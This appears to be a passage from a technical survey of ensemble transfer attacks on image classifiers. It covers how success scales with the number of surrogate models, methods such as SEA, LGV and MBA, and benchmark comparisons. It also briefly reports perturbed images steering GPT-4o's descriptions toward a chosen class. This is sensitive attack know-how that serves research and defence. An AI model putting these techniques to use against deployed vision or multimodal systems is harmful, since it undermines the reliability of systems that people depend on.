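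Apart from those services, the targets in both 2025 papers were trained to predict image labels, and none were encoders that learn from unlabelled images or, like CLIP, from captions. In Springer and colleagues' targeted tests, examples crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled CLIP even less often than they fooled a ViT, so a difference in training may hinder transfer at least as much as a difference in architecture. Those tests used a single surrogate, and neither 2025 paper shows whether mixing CNNs with transformers would improve transfer between models trained in different ways.

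## How much each additional model adds

Most of the ensembles described so far had three to eight surrogates. In their 2024 study of scaling, Liu and colleagues used up to 64 and proposed that the attack success rate grows with the logarithm of the number of surrogates. If that is right, an attacker can estimate how much the next model would raise the success rate before running it.

### Up to 64 surrogates

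Liu and colleagues drew random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 models from a pool of 64 ImageNet classifiers from public repositories. They used these ensembles to attack seven held-out models, including Swin transformers, ConvNeXts and ResNeXts. The targeted attacks used 100 images, five target classes (cat, car, ship, deer and bird), a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 40 steps.

The SSA-CWA attack combines CWA with *spectrum simulation*, which randomly alters the image's frequency components and averages the gradient over several altered copies. In a test with three target models and two target classes, adding spectrum simulation raised CWA's success rate by 6 to 26 percentage points. On Swin v2 with "car" as the target class, for example, the rate rose from 44% to 65%.

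As published, the algorithm keeps CWA's loop through the surrogates but omits its backward step. The loop complicates comparisons between ensemble sizes because the attack updates the image once per surrogate in each step. Over 40 steps, a single surrogate gets 40 updates and an ensemble of 64 gets 2,560. Some of the benefit of a large ensemble may therefore come from the longer search. The paper doesn't test this by giving a small ensemble the same number of updates.

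The fitted law is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(T) = \alpha\ln T + C,$$

where T is the number of surrogates, C the success rate with one surrogate and α the slope. The mean squared error of the fit lies between 0.0023 and 0.0040 for the five target classes, so a typical measurement is 5 or 6 percentage points away from its line. With 100 images, chance alone gives a success rate near 50% a standard error of 5 points, so a much closer fit was hardly possible.

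Results varied most for small ensembles, where they depend on which models are drawn. Only one ensemble of 64 can be drawn from a pool of 64, so the choice of models adds no variation at that size.

### What a logarithm implies

Doubling the ensemble always adds α ln 2, or about 0.69α, so going from 32 to 64 models gains as much as going from 1 to 2. Adding one model to an ensemble of T models gains α ln((T+1)/T), which is close to α/T when T is large.

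Liu and colleagues report an improvement of more than 30% against image classifiers from scaling the ensemble. If that means 30 percentage points between 1 and 64 models, each of the six doublings adds 5 points and α is about 7.2. The second model adds 5 points, the fifth 1.6, the seventeenth 0.4 and the sixty-fifth 0.1. Each doubling of the ensemble also doubles the number of gradients to compute. At 5 points per doubling, spectrum simulation gave the same gain as one to five doublings.

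A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the law must fail once the ensemble is large enough. One way to model this is to give each image a threshold, the number of surrogates at which the attack on it begins to succeed. The success rate with T surrogates is then the share of images with a threshold of T or less. If the success rate rises in a straight line on a logarithmic axis, as many images must have thresholds between 1 and 2 as between 32 and 64. If the logarithms of the thresholds follow a bell-shaped distribution instead, the success rate follows an S-curve. The table compares an invented S-curve, rising from 20% to 80%, with the straight line that best fits its first seven points.

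| Surrogates | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 20% |
| 4 | 40% | 39% |
| 16 | 60% | 61% |
| 64 | 81% | 80% |
| 128 | 91% | 86% |
| 256 | 102% | 91% |

Up to 64 models, a logarithmic law and the middle of an S-curve differ by about one point, far less than the scatter in the measurements, so the experiment can't distinguish them. At 256 models, only the S-curve remains possible.

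The untargeted test shows how much the straight line depends on the perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues cut the budget to 2/255 for this test because success easily reached 100% at larger budgets. At the usual budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, an untargeted attack on these targets would therefore reach 100% well before 64 surrogates, and adding more models would not improve it.

This also limits another of their claims, that for a given target class α depends only on the target model and is the same for models with the same architecture. The budget must also affect α, since the slope is zero once every attack succeeds. The attack algorithm must affect it too, because they report the linear trend with SVRE, CWA and SSA-CWA but not with MI-FGSM.

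### The convergence theorem

The theory behind the law treats surrogates as a random sample. Let L(x) be the attack loss averaged over the whole population of classifiers and x* the image that minimises it. The attacker finds x̂, which minimises the average loss over T surrogates. If the surrogates are independent draws from the population and x̂ approaches x*, then for large T

$$T\left(L(\hat x)-L(x^{*})\right) \;\to\; \tfrac12\|S\|^2, \qquad S\sim\mathcal N\left(0,\;H^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,H^{-1/2}\right).$$

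H is the Hessian of L at x*, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the individual models' gradients there. (The paper's main text prints the exponents as +1/2, but its appendix has the correct sign.)

As when estimating a quantity from a sample, the mean gradient of T surrogates has a random error proportional to 1/√T. This error displaces the attacker's image by an amount that is also roughly proportional to 1/√T. Near a minimum the loss grows with the square of the displacement, so the *loss gap*, L(x̂) − L(x*), shrinks as 1/T. Its average is the trace of H⁻¹Σ divided by 2T, so an attacker needs more models when their gradients disagree strongly and the loss is only gently curved.

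A second theorem claims that Σ equals H when the loss is cross-entropy. S is then a vector of D independent standard normal values, where D is the number of pixel values, and the average gap becomes

$$\frac{D}{2T}.$$

With 150,528 pixel values and 64 surrogates, the predicted gap is 1,176. The measured losses were between 0 and 10, and the gap can't be larger than the loss because cross-entropy is never negative. Random variation in which models were drawn can't explain the difference, because the predicted gap has a standard deviation of only about 4. The prediction falls below 10 only with more than 7,500 surrogates.

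This means that T = 64 is far too small for the formula to apply, so the formula can't explain what happens between 1 and 64. The theorem could still hold in the limit of large T.

The proof also assumes that the gradient is zero at both x̂ and x*. Within a perturbation budget, the best image usually has many pixel values at the limit, where the slope would still push them further. The slope for such a pixel will usually have the same sign in a moderately large ensemble as in the whole population, so x̂ and x* have the same value there and only the remaining pixels contribute to the gap. The real gap could therefore be far smaller than D/2T. For it to fall below 10 with 64 surrogates, however, fewer than 1,280 pixel values, or 0.9% of the image, could remain inside the limits.

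### Does the covariance equal the curvature?

The claim that Σ equals H resembles a well-known identity from maximum-likelihood estimation, but the conditions for that identity are missing here. Let p be the probability that one model gives to the target class. Differentiating its loss twice gives

$$\nabla^2(-\log p) = (\nabla\log p)(\nabla\log p)^{\top} - \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p}.$$

At x*, where the average gradient is zero, averaging over the models turns this into

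$$H = \Sigma - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla^2 p}{p}\right].$$

The two matrices are equal only if the last term is zero. In maximum-likelihood estimation it is zero, because outcomes occur with probability p and their probabilities sum to one for any parameter values. An attacker instead fixes the class in advance and averages over models, so the term need not be zero.

The simplest counterexample is an ensemble of identical copies, where Σ is zero but H generally isn't, and the true gap is zero for any T. Models that differ can also violate the identity. With two classes, if each model's margin is linear in the pixels and every model gives the target class the same probability p, then Σ and H are the same matrix multiplied by (1 − p)² and p(1 − p) respectively, so they match only at p = 0.5. At p = 0.9, when the attack is going well, the covariance Σ is a ninth of the curvature H.

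The general 1/T result doesn't depend on this identity, but it requires independent surrogates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that public models trained on ImageNet don't strictly meet this condition, and they describe the theorems as a sign of convergence rather than an account of their measurements. The bound by Yao and colleagues allows dependence but is too loose to predict a slope with realistic numbers.

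### An exponential fall in the loss?

Liu and colleagues also say that the loss on the target models falls exponentially with the number of surrogates. But they fit the loss with straight lines on a graph with a logarithmic horizontal axis, and such a line represents a loss that falls by a fixed amount each time the number of surrogates doubles. The table uses invented numbers to show how different the shapes of three curves are, though all three fall from a loss of 8 with one surrogate to 2 with 64.

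| Surrogates | Logarithmic | 1/T, towards a floor of 1.9 | Exponential, towards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| 32 | 3 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 64 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Only the logarithmic curve is a straight line on the paper's axis. "Exponentially" may refer to the number of surrogates, which has to grow exponentially for the loss to fall at a steady rate. That is much less favourable than an exponential fall in the loss.

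The fitted lines don't agree with the 1/T theorem either. Under 1/T, going from 32 to 64 surrogates would reduce the loss by only a thirty-second as much as going from 1 to 2. Under the fitted law, the two reductions are equal. An attacker who believed the fitted law would therefore keep doubling the number of surrogates until they ran out of compute, instead of stopping after a few models as they would if they believed the theorem.

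### Defended and multimodal targets

The same attack, using the same normally trained surrogates, also became more successful against six defended classifiers as the ensemble grew. Two of the classifiers were adversarially trained, one on FGSM examples and one with ensemble adversarial training. The other four clean the image before classifying it. One reduces the number of brightness levels, one applies JPEG compression, one uses a denoising network called HGD, and one, DiffPure, adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model.

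Liu and colleagues report that enlarging the ensemble raised success by more than 70% against HGD, 30% against DiffPure and 20% against the adversarially trained models. If these are percentage points gained over six doublings, success rose by about 12, 5 and 3 points per doubling. The law would fail first against HGD, where at most 30 points remain and a gain of 12 points per doubling would bring success to 100% before the ensemble reached 400 models.

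They conclude that more surrogates can break adversarial training, but the evidence covers only two models, neither of which had the multi-step adversarial training used for most later robust classifiers. The steady rise against DiffPure is more informative, because none of the surrogates included anything like its cleaning step.

Liu and colleagues also used 12 image encoders, including CLIP, as surrogates and found the same trend against multimodal language models from 2024. When they perturbed images towards "cat" with a budget of 16/255, 99% of GPT-4o's descriptions mentioned a cat. When they perturbed images towards "car" with the same budget, 52% mentioned a car.

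### More models or more kinds of model?

As the random ensembles grew, they also became more varied. The pool of 64 covers 26 architecture families, from eight RegNets and seven VGGs to fifteen families with a single model each. Eleven of the models are vision transformers, counting hybrids such as MaxViT and CvT. The make-up of a random ensemble follows from these numbers:

| Ensemble size | Average number of families | Chance of including a transformer |
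|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 32% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 54% |
| 8 | 6.7 | 80% |
| 16 | 11.4 | 97% |
| 32 | 17.6 | over 99% |
| 64 | 26 | 100% |

Up to 16 models, part of the gain on Swin may come from the growing chance that the ensemble includes a transformer. Nearly every larger ensemble has one, so further gains must have another source. But each doubling still adds new model families, and the study includes no ensembles that grow within a single family. Its α therefore measures the combined effect of more models and more kinds of model, averaged over random choices from a pool that includes old or small networks such as AlexNet and SqueezeNet.

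The same problem affects the growing ensembles of Yao and colleagues, who added fully connected networks first and CNNs afterwards. Their larger ensembles therefore also contained models more similar to the target, a ResNet-18.

The CIFAR-10 experiments that Chen and colleagues ran for AdaEA contain four cases in which one ensemble is another plus a single model. All four use plain averaging:

| Three surrogates | Fourth surrogate | Success on CNNs | Success on transformers |
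|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Inception v3, ViT-T | DeiT-T | 26.5% → 31.6% | 12.5% → 24.4% |
| ResNet-18, Inception v3, ViT-T | BiT-50 | 26.5% → 57.3% | 12.5% → 22.5% |
| ResNet-18, Inception v3, BiT-50 | ViT-T | 50.9% → 57.3% | 10.8% → 22.5% |
| ViT-T, DeiT-T, Swin-T | ResNet-18 | 36.7% → 43.8% | 69.8% → 54.5% |

Adding a fourth model raised success rates by 5 to 31 points on CNN targets, while on transformer targets the effect ranged from a 12-point gain to a 15-point loss. BiT-50's large gain on CNNs comes partly from its close relative BiT-101, on which success rose from 13% to 73%. Its gain on the other two CNN targets averaged 16 points. In the last row, adding ResNet-18 to three transformers lowered success on all three transformer targets.

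With such differences, a single rate of improvement per model can't predict the effect of adding a particular one. Still, there is some sign that simply having more models helps. Adding BiT-50, a CNN, raised attack success on transformers by 10 points, nearly as much as adding a second transformer did.

Adding a fourth surrogate helped more consistently in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*. With plain MI-FGSM ensembles, going from three models to four raised success by 2 to 7 points on each of eight targets, and average success from 40.6% to 45.2%. Running time rose by 20% and memory use by 38%. Under the logarithmic law, this 4.6-point gain corresponds to 11 points per doubling, about twice the slope estimated above for the 64 surrogates. The comparison is rough because the attacks and targets differ.

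In Zou and colleagues' tests with mixed ensembles, increasing the number of surrogates from four to eight improved plain averaging by 15.6 percentage points. A logarithmic curve through those two results predicts 65.5% for six surrogates, close to the 66.4% they measured. But the three measurements cover only one doubling of ensemble size, and the added surrogates were closely related to some of the targets.

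### Five networks with one design

In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) attacked a ResNet-50 using up to five surrogates with the same architecture, ResNet-18. They trained the surrogates on 100 ImageNet classes, none of which appeared in the attacked images. Their method, output diversified sampling (ODS), also queries the target, so the results don't measure transfer alone.

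ODS gives a random weight between −1 and 1 to each of a surrogate's logits and follows the gradient of the weighted sum:

$$v = \frac{\nabla_x\left(w^{\top} z(x)\right)}{\left\|\nabla_x\left(w^{\top} z(x)\right)\right\|_2}.$$

The *Boundary Attack* starts from an image that the target already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping only steps that leave it misclassified. It normally proposes steps at random. With ODS added, each proposal comes from a randomly chosen surrogate. The score is the median Euclidean distance between the final image and the original, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Smaller distances mean a stronger attack.

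| Surrogates | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 1,000 queries | Targeted, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 73.94 | 27.05 |
| 1 | 1.66 | 47.86 | 20.46 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 43.45 | 13.78 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 41.63 | 11.14 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 41.65 | 9.64 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 41.67 | 8.39 |

Adding surrogates helped even though they all had the same design and training recipe. For targeted attacks with 10,000 queries, the second model shortened the distance by 6.7, the third by 2.6, the fourth by 1.5 and the fifth by 1.25. Going from one surrogate to two cut the distance by about a third, as did going from two to four. With only 1,000 queries, surrogates beyond the third didn't help, presumably because there were too few queries to make use of the extra variety.

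A second experiment by Tashiro and colleagues used four architectures trained on the full dataset and a different query attack, SimBA, which needed these average numbers of queries for an untargeted success on ResNet-50:

| Surrogates | Average queries |
|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 274 |
| DenseNet-121 | 342 |
| MobileNetV2 | 475 |
| VGG-19 | 660 |
| ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 | 223 |
| VGG-19 and MobileNetV2 | 374 |
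| All four | 241 |

The two best surrogates did slightly better than all four. ODS picks a surrogate at random for each query, so half of the proposals from the full set came from the two weaker models. With the Boundary Attack, the full set did clearly better on targeted attacks, with a median distance of 3.76 after 10,000 queries, compared with 6.22 for the best pair. A weak surrogate can therefore help or hurt depending on the attack, even when the target and the other surrogates stay the same.

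### Why similar models should saturate sooner

A simple calculation with gradients gives a reason to expect both a roughly logarithmic rise and a ceiling. Suppose that every pair of surrogates has gradients with a cosine of a, and that each surrogate's gradient has a cosine of b with the target's. The mean of K surrogate gradients of equal length then has a cosine with the target's gradient of

$$b\,\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,a}} .$$

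The earlier version of this calculation used 0.03 for both a and b. Raising a to 0.1 and leaving b at 0.03 represents surrogates that resemble one another more than they resemble the target, as they might if they all came from one model family.

| Surrogates | Varied ensemble (a = 0.03) | Similar ensemble (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| 16 | 0.100 | 0.076 |
| 64 | 0.141 | 0.089 |
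| 256 | 0.163 | 0.093 |
| Limit | 0.173 | 0.095 |

For the varied ensemble, increasing the number of models from 4 to 16 and from 16 to 64 adds almost the same amount each time, as it would under a logarithmic law, but the next step adds only half as much. The curve bends at around 1/a models, which is 33 for the varied ensemble and 10 for the similar one. At that point, the cosine is roughly 70% of its limit, b/√a.

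The calculation gives a cosine rather than a success rate, and it assumes equal cosines, which real models don't have. Still, it shows how the number and variety of models can work together. Adding models averages out whatever is specific to each of them, even if they all share one design. Variety lowers a, which raises the ceiling and lets more models be added before another stops being worthwhile, provided that the new models are as closely aligned with the target as the old ones.

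## Getting the effect of many models at the cost of a few

If attack success grows with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, each doubling of that number raises success by the same amount. An attacker can avoid much of the added computation by using different models at different steps of the attack, or by making many surrogates out of one network.

### What an ensemble attack costs

A plain attack with K surrogates and N steps computes K × N gradients per image, so 20 surrogates and 10 steps take 200 gradients. Each gradient requires a forward and a backward pass through one network. The number of gradients is only a rough guide to running time, because networks differ in size. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, a plain attack on 1,000 images took 1.8 minutes with four ResNets but 6.4 minutes with four dual path networks, a heavier kind of CNN.

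The intermediate results that backpropagation needs take up most of the memory, and the parameters take up little. In the same tests, the parameters of four models occupied 0.96 GB, while an attack that used three of the four at each step needed 13.3 GB at its peak. Keeping many networks loaded therefore takes much less memory than differentiating through all of them at once.

The fusion rule also affects memory use. With loss fusion, the attacker can process one surrogate at a time and add up the gradients. Logit fusion with a single backward pass has to keep the intermediate results of all K surrogates in memory. To save memory, the attacker can first run every surrogate forwards to get the fused probabilities and then process the surrogates one by one, but this adds K forward passes per step.

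### Different models at different steps

Most ensemble attacks use the same surrogates at every step. The Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA), from *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, instead draws m models from a pool of s at each step. It averages their logits and updates the image as MI-FGSM does. The number of gradients per step depends only on m, but the whole attack can use many more models. With m = 1, SEA becomes a sequential attack.

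The paper distinguishes *within-iteration diversity*, the variety among the models used in one step, from *cross-iteration diversity*, the variety over the whole attack. Only increasing the first requires more gradients. In a small test against four defended classifiers, MI-FGSM with three fixed surrogates succeeded in 30.8% of cases. Drawing three at random at each step from a pool of four raised this to 35.1%, and using all four at every step gave 35.2%. Random drawing therefore gained nearly the full benefit of the fourth model without extra gradients.

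The paper's measurements of diversity are less convincing. It measures cross-iteration diversity by the cosine between the mean gradients of successive steps, where a lower value means more diversity. Enlarging the pool from three models to four lowered this cosine only from 0.0023 to 0.0022. Even with the same three models throughout, successive gradients were almost orthogonal, so the measure could hardly register a change of models. (If such low values are typical, they also count against SVRE's correction, which needs similar gradients at nearby images.)

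The main experiment used a pool of 20 CNNs of eight types. The targets were two CNNs, two transformers and four defences. The attacks ran for ten steps with a perturbation budget of 16. The table shows average success for four of the eight base attacks and for all eight together.

| Base attack | Four fixed models | Four drawn from 20 at each step | All 20 at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72.6% | 88.4% | 93.2% |
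| TIM | 79.0% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| DIM | 86.5% | 90.6% | 96.8% |
| PGN | 92.9% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| Average of all eight | 82.4% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

SEA outperformed the fixed four-model ensemble by 8.5 points on average while computing the same number of gradients. This is two thirds of the gain from using all 20 models at every step, which requires five times as many gradients. The benefit was largest with MI-FGSM and smallest with PGN, which already averages gradients over 20 copies of the image and so had little room for improvement. Even with two models per step instead of four, SEA outperformed the fixed ensemble with seven of the eight base attacks.

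SEA also did better than the more elaborate ensemble methods, with MI-FGSM as the base attack:

| Attack | Average success | Minutes for 1,000 images | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 72.6% | 5.4 | 18.4 GB |
| CWA | 73.2% | 9.1 | 20.1 GB |
| AdaEA | 73.8% | 88.7 | 19.1 GB |
| SVRE | 79.8% | 36.8 | 15.5 GB |
| SMER | 80.4% | 92.9 | 21.9 GB |
| SEA | 88.4% | 5.9 | 14.1 GB |

SEA used about 18 different models over the attack, while the other methods used four, so the comparison doesn't show that SEA is a better way to combine a given set of models. In the small test with a pool of four, SEA did no better than plain averaging over all four.

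### Random selection

Despite its name, SEA doesn't select models by any criterion. The published algorithm draws them at random, independently at each step. Over N steps, the expected number of different models is

$$\mathbb{E}[n] = s\left(1-\left(1-\frac{m}{s}\right)^{N}\right),$$

which gives 17.9 for ten steps with four models from a pool of 20, and 13.0 with two models per step.

The paper compares this random selection with two alternatives, using two models per step. One also draws at random but never reuses a model, so ten steps cover all 20. The other learns the probability of picking each model.

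| Selection | MI-FGSM | TIM |
|---|---|---|
| Random, models can recur in later steps | 83.5% | 86.4% |
| Random, each model used once | 85.5% | 87.6% |
| Learned probabilities | 83.0% | 85.9% |

Learning the selection probabilities worked no better than picking models at random. Using every model once helped slightly, so covering the pool evenly seems to matter more than finding the best models for each step.

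When the researchers enlarged the pool from 4 to 40 models and still sampled four per step, success rose quickly up to about 20 models and more slowly after that. Part of the slowdown comes from the sampling, because ten steps of four draws each reach only 26 of the 40 models on average. Sampling without reuse across steps would include all 40 for the same number of gradients.

The choice of models in the pool still matters. In a test with a pool of three CNNs, the attack fooled the transformer DeiT-B in 58.8% of cases. Adding a ResNet-50 to the pool raised this to 63.7%, while adding a ViT-B raised it to 84.4%.

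The attacker also needs quick access to all the models. Twenty of them took up about a fifth of the memory on a 24 GB graphics card. If the models don't fit, the attacker has to load them as needed, which takes 3.7 seconds each on average. Loading four new models for each of the last nine steps would add more than two minutes to SEA's running time.

### Many surrogates from one network

SEA is of little use to an attacker who has only one model. Many ImageNet models are free to download, but a specialised dataset may have no public models, and training several from scratch takes a lot of computation. Some methods therefore make all the members of an ensemble from a single network. Ghost Networks, for example, randomly switches off units or rescales the connections that bypass layers, neither of which requires training.

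*LGV* (large geometric vicinity) continues training a finished network for ten epochs at a constant, high learning rate. The large steps keep the weights from settling, so they move through the region around the original solution. The method saves the weights four times per epoch, which gives 40 models. The attack shuffles these models and uses one per step, so it needs no more gradients than an attack on a single network.

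Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, replace the single set of weights with a probability distribution. In Bayesian statistics, the *posterior* describes which parameter values are plausible given the data. Their attack, known as MBA, approximates it and draws new networks from it:

1. Fine-tune a trained network for ten epochs so that its training loss L stays low even if the weights shift in the worst direction. With a linear approximation, this means minimising

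$$L(w)+\lambda\left\|\nabla_w L(w)\right\|_2 .$$

2. Record the average w̄ of the weights during fine-tuning and the variance of each weight, which form the diagonal matrix Σ.
3. At each step of the attack, draw new weights from a normal distribution with mean w̄ and covariance Σ + σ²I, and attack the average loss of the sampled networks.

The σ² term adds the same amount of random variation to every weight. MBA uses the same learning rate and number of epochs as LGV, but adds the penalty in step 1 and can draw any number of members. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023) extends this approach by also varying the input image.

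At the CVPR conference in 2025, Li, He and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model’s Training*, proposed using the intermediate states of an ordinary training run. They reason that a network first learns what the task requires and later picks up details of its training data that don't transfer. They measure this overfitting by the gap between training accuracy and validation accuracy, and give checkpoint t the importance

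$$p_t=\frac{e^{-k\,\mathrm{gap}_t}}{\sum_j e^{-k\,\mathrm{gap}_j}}, \qquad k=1 .$$

The reported concentration of importance implies that the gap is in percentage points, so each extra point divides a checkpoint's importance by 2.7. The attack discards checkpoints with less than 60% of the final validation accuracy. It then keeps the most important of the rest until they account for 98% of the total importance. About 40 remain, and they get equal weight.

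| Method | Training | Members | Gradients per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 10 epochs after a normal run of 130 | 40 saved sets of weights | 1 |
| MBA | 10 epochs after a normal run, with two gradients per update | Any number of random samples | One per sampled network |
| Checkpoints | One normal run of 100 epochs | About 40 | About 40, or 4 in a cheaper version |

The training takes much more computation than the attack itself. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, so ten epochs take about 12 million gradients, or 24 million for MBA. A ten-step attack with four surrogates on 1,000 images takes 40,000 gradients. LGV's extra training therefore takes about as much computation as attacking 300,000 images with four downloaded models. Deriving members saves computation mainly when the attacker would otherwise have to train several networks.

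Sampling weights can also require extra computation that is easy to overlook. Many CNNs store statistics of their activations, which become inaccurate when the weights change. In LGV's experiments with random noise on the weights, the researchers updated these statistics for every new network with a forward pass over 10% of the training data. LGV's own ensemble members don't need this update because training keeps their statistics current.

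### More members or better ones?

An ensemble of derived members may do well because it has many members or because the extra training produces a better surrogate. *LGV* provides some evidence on both. With a ResNet-50 as the starting network and a budget of 4/255, these were the average success rates on eight CNN targets:

| Surrogate | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original network | 23.1% |
| Original network with random noise on the weights | 31.4% |
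| Ghost Networks | 33.6% |
| One network with LGV's average weights | 50.3% |
| All 40 LGV members, one per step | 70.9% |

A single network made by averaging the 40 sets of weights provides more than half of LGV's gain, and the full set adds another 20 points. Yet most of LGV's members are worse surrogates on their own than the original network. Their errors evidently differ enough to cancel when the attacker combines the members or averages their weights.

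MBA's results also point to both effects. The table gives I-FGSM's success with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 8/255, averaged over VGG-19, ResNet-152, Inception v3, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet.

| Surrogate | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original network | 31.5% |
| Random noise on the weights, no fine-tuning | 56.3% |
| Random noise, with fine-tuning | 82.9% |
| Random noise and recorded variance, with fine-tuning | 92.7% |

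Noise added 25 points without any training, and fine-tuning added another 27. Over all ten CNN targets in its main test, MBA reached 91.3%, compared with 72.3% for LGV. It also scores among the highest in Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

Attacks using checkpoints chosen by importance fooled CNNs in 89.1% of cases, compared with 80.8% for checkpoints chosen uniformly at random. Adding the most overfitted checkpoints to a large set lowered the success rate.

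### When derived members can replace other architectures

Averaging over models derived from one network doesn't remove the peculiarities of its architecture, however many models an attacker uses. LGV's adversarial examples, built from one ResNet-50, fooled another ResNet-50 in 95.4% of cases, three related designs in 82 to 86%, DenseNet-201 in 69.3% and Inception v3 in only 25.3%. These tests compare LGV with other attacks that use a single ResNet-50, so they don't show how it compares with an ensemble of several architectures.

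Li, Guo and colleagues compared MBA, using only a ResNet-50, with an ensemble of ResNet-50, Inception v3, MobileNet and MNASNet. On seven CNN targets, MBA succeeded in 92.2% of cases, while the ensemble reached 46.6% with plain averaging and 57.5% with SVRE. (The paper's text gives MBA's result as 91.3%, but that is its average over ten targets.) However, the four networks in the ensemble had only ordinary training, while MBA's network had its special fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show that samples from one network are more useful than equally well-prepared networks of different designs.

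When Li, Guo and colleagues applied MBA to both a ResNet-50 and a MobileNet, success rose only to 93.1%, or 93.7% with SVRE. This suggests a second CNN adds little against CNN targets, although there was not much room left for improvement. Against four vision transformers, MBA with the ResNet-50 averaged 29.2% success, six times the rate of plain I-FGSM but far below its own rate against CNNs.

The checkpoint study allows a closer comparison because one version uses the same number of gradients per step as the mixed ensemble. All attacks in the table used I-FGSM with ten steps and a budget of 16/255.

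| Surrogates | Models per step | Four CNN targets | Four transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Inception v3, ViT-T, DeiT-T | 4 | 52.4% | 37.6% |
| LGV members of ResNet-18 | 4 | 76.7% | 22.4% |
| LGV members of ResNet-18 | 40 | 85.2% | 29.1% |
| Checkpoints of ResNet-18 | 4 | 82.1% | 26.8% |
| Checkpoints of ResNet-18 | About 40 | 89.1% | 33.3% |
| Checkpoints of ViT-T | Not limited to 4 | 40.7% | 45.9% |

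With four gradients per step, ResNet-18's checkpoints beat the mixed ensemble by 30 points on CNNs but lost by 11 on transformers. Even with ten times as many gradients, they still trailed on transformers. ViT-T's checkpoints showed the opposite pattern. Derived members can therefore replace a mixed ensemble when the attacker knows the target's family, but not when the target may come from a different family.

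Li, He and colleagues also compared equal numbers of models on CIFAR-10. They independently trained ten networks of each of four CNN designs, giving 40 surrogates. Adversarial examples crafted on these fooled the CNN targets in 98.2% of cases, compared with 99.9% for the checkpoints of a single ResNet-18. The checkpoints thus matched 40 training runs with only one, but both rates are too close to 100% to show which set is better against a harder target. The study's low result for LGV on CIFAR-10, 62.3%, is also questionable, since Li, Guo and colleagues measured 79.2% with a quarter of the budget, though on partly different targets.

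Sharing training data seems to be less of a handicap than sharing an architecture. When the surrogate was trained on only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, all from a separate part of the dataset than the targets' images, attacks using its checkpoints still succeeded in 98.4% of cases. With training images from another source, the rate was 98.2%. These tests varied how much data the surrogate shared with the targets, but not how much the ensemble members shared with one another.

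Independently trained networks are also somewhat less useful as surrogates if they all come from one family. In SEA's experiments, plain averaging over four models from a single family succeeded in 55 to 70% of cases, depending on the family, against six targets that were not among the surrogates. An ensemble with one model from each of the same four families reached 72%. This was only two points above the best single family, so for these CNNs the choice of family mattered more than mixing families.

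Deriving members from two different families gave the best results in the checkpoint study. Combining checkpoints of ResNet-18 and ViT-T raised success to 91.1% on CNNs and 61.8% on transformers, compared with 45.9% on transformers for ViT-T's checkpoints alone. The same mixture didn't help LGV, where adding ViT-T variants to the ResNet-18 variants lowered success on CNNs from 85.2% to 71.8% and left success on transformers at about 29%. LGV's ViT-T variants alone reached only 28.6% on transformers, much less than ViT-T's checkpoints, so LGV's high learning rate may not suit ViT-T.

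## How the methods compare under one test

Most comparisons of ensemble attacks come from papers that introduce one of the methods being compared, and the surrogates, targets and baselines differ from paper to paper. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues presented a benchmark in which they compared plain averaging with seven other ensemble attacks under the same conditions. Four of the seven use the same surrogates as plain averaging but process them in a more elaborate way. Three of these did about as well as plain averaging, and the fourth did much worse.

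### Untargeted results

Wang and colleagues used four CNNs as surrogates: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3. The attacks used 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255, with MI-FGSM as the default base attack. Each attack was tested on 13 models: the four surrogates, four undefended transformer-type networks (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defences. The defences were an adversarially trained classifier, randomised smoothing (which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image) and three methods that clean the image before classifying it (HGD, NRP and DiffPure).

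The first column below is the published average success rate over all 13 models. The other columns average the published success rates within each group. The last row, for comparison, comes from the benchmark's tests with a single surrogate.

| Attack | All 13 models | Four CNNs | Four transformer-type targets | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA | 74.1% | 98.9% | 71.0% | 56.6% |
| AdaEA | 67.1% | 99.6% | 54.1% | 51.5% |
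| Plain averaging | 66.8% | 99.7% | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| SVRE | 66.2% | 99.6% | 54.2% | 49.2% |
| SMER | 65.3% | 96.0% | 55.3% | 48.7% |
| CWA | 59.7% | 96.8% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| LGV | 58.8% | 91.3% | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| Ghost Networks | 43.9% | 74.7% | 24.7% | 34.5% |
| MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone | 38.3% | 62.2% | 22.8% | 31.5% |

The published averages combine transfer to other models with success on the surrogates, which changes the ranking. Across all 13 models, SMER scores 1.5 points lower than plain averaging, but it scores 0.9 points higher on the transformer-type targets.

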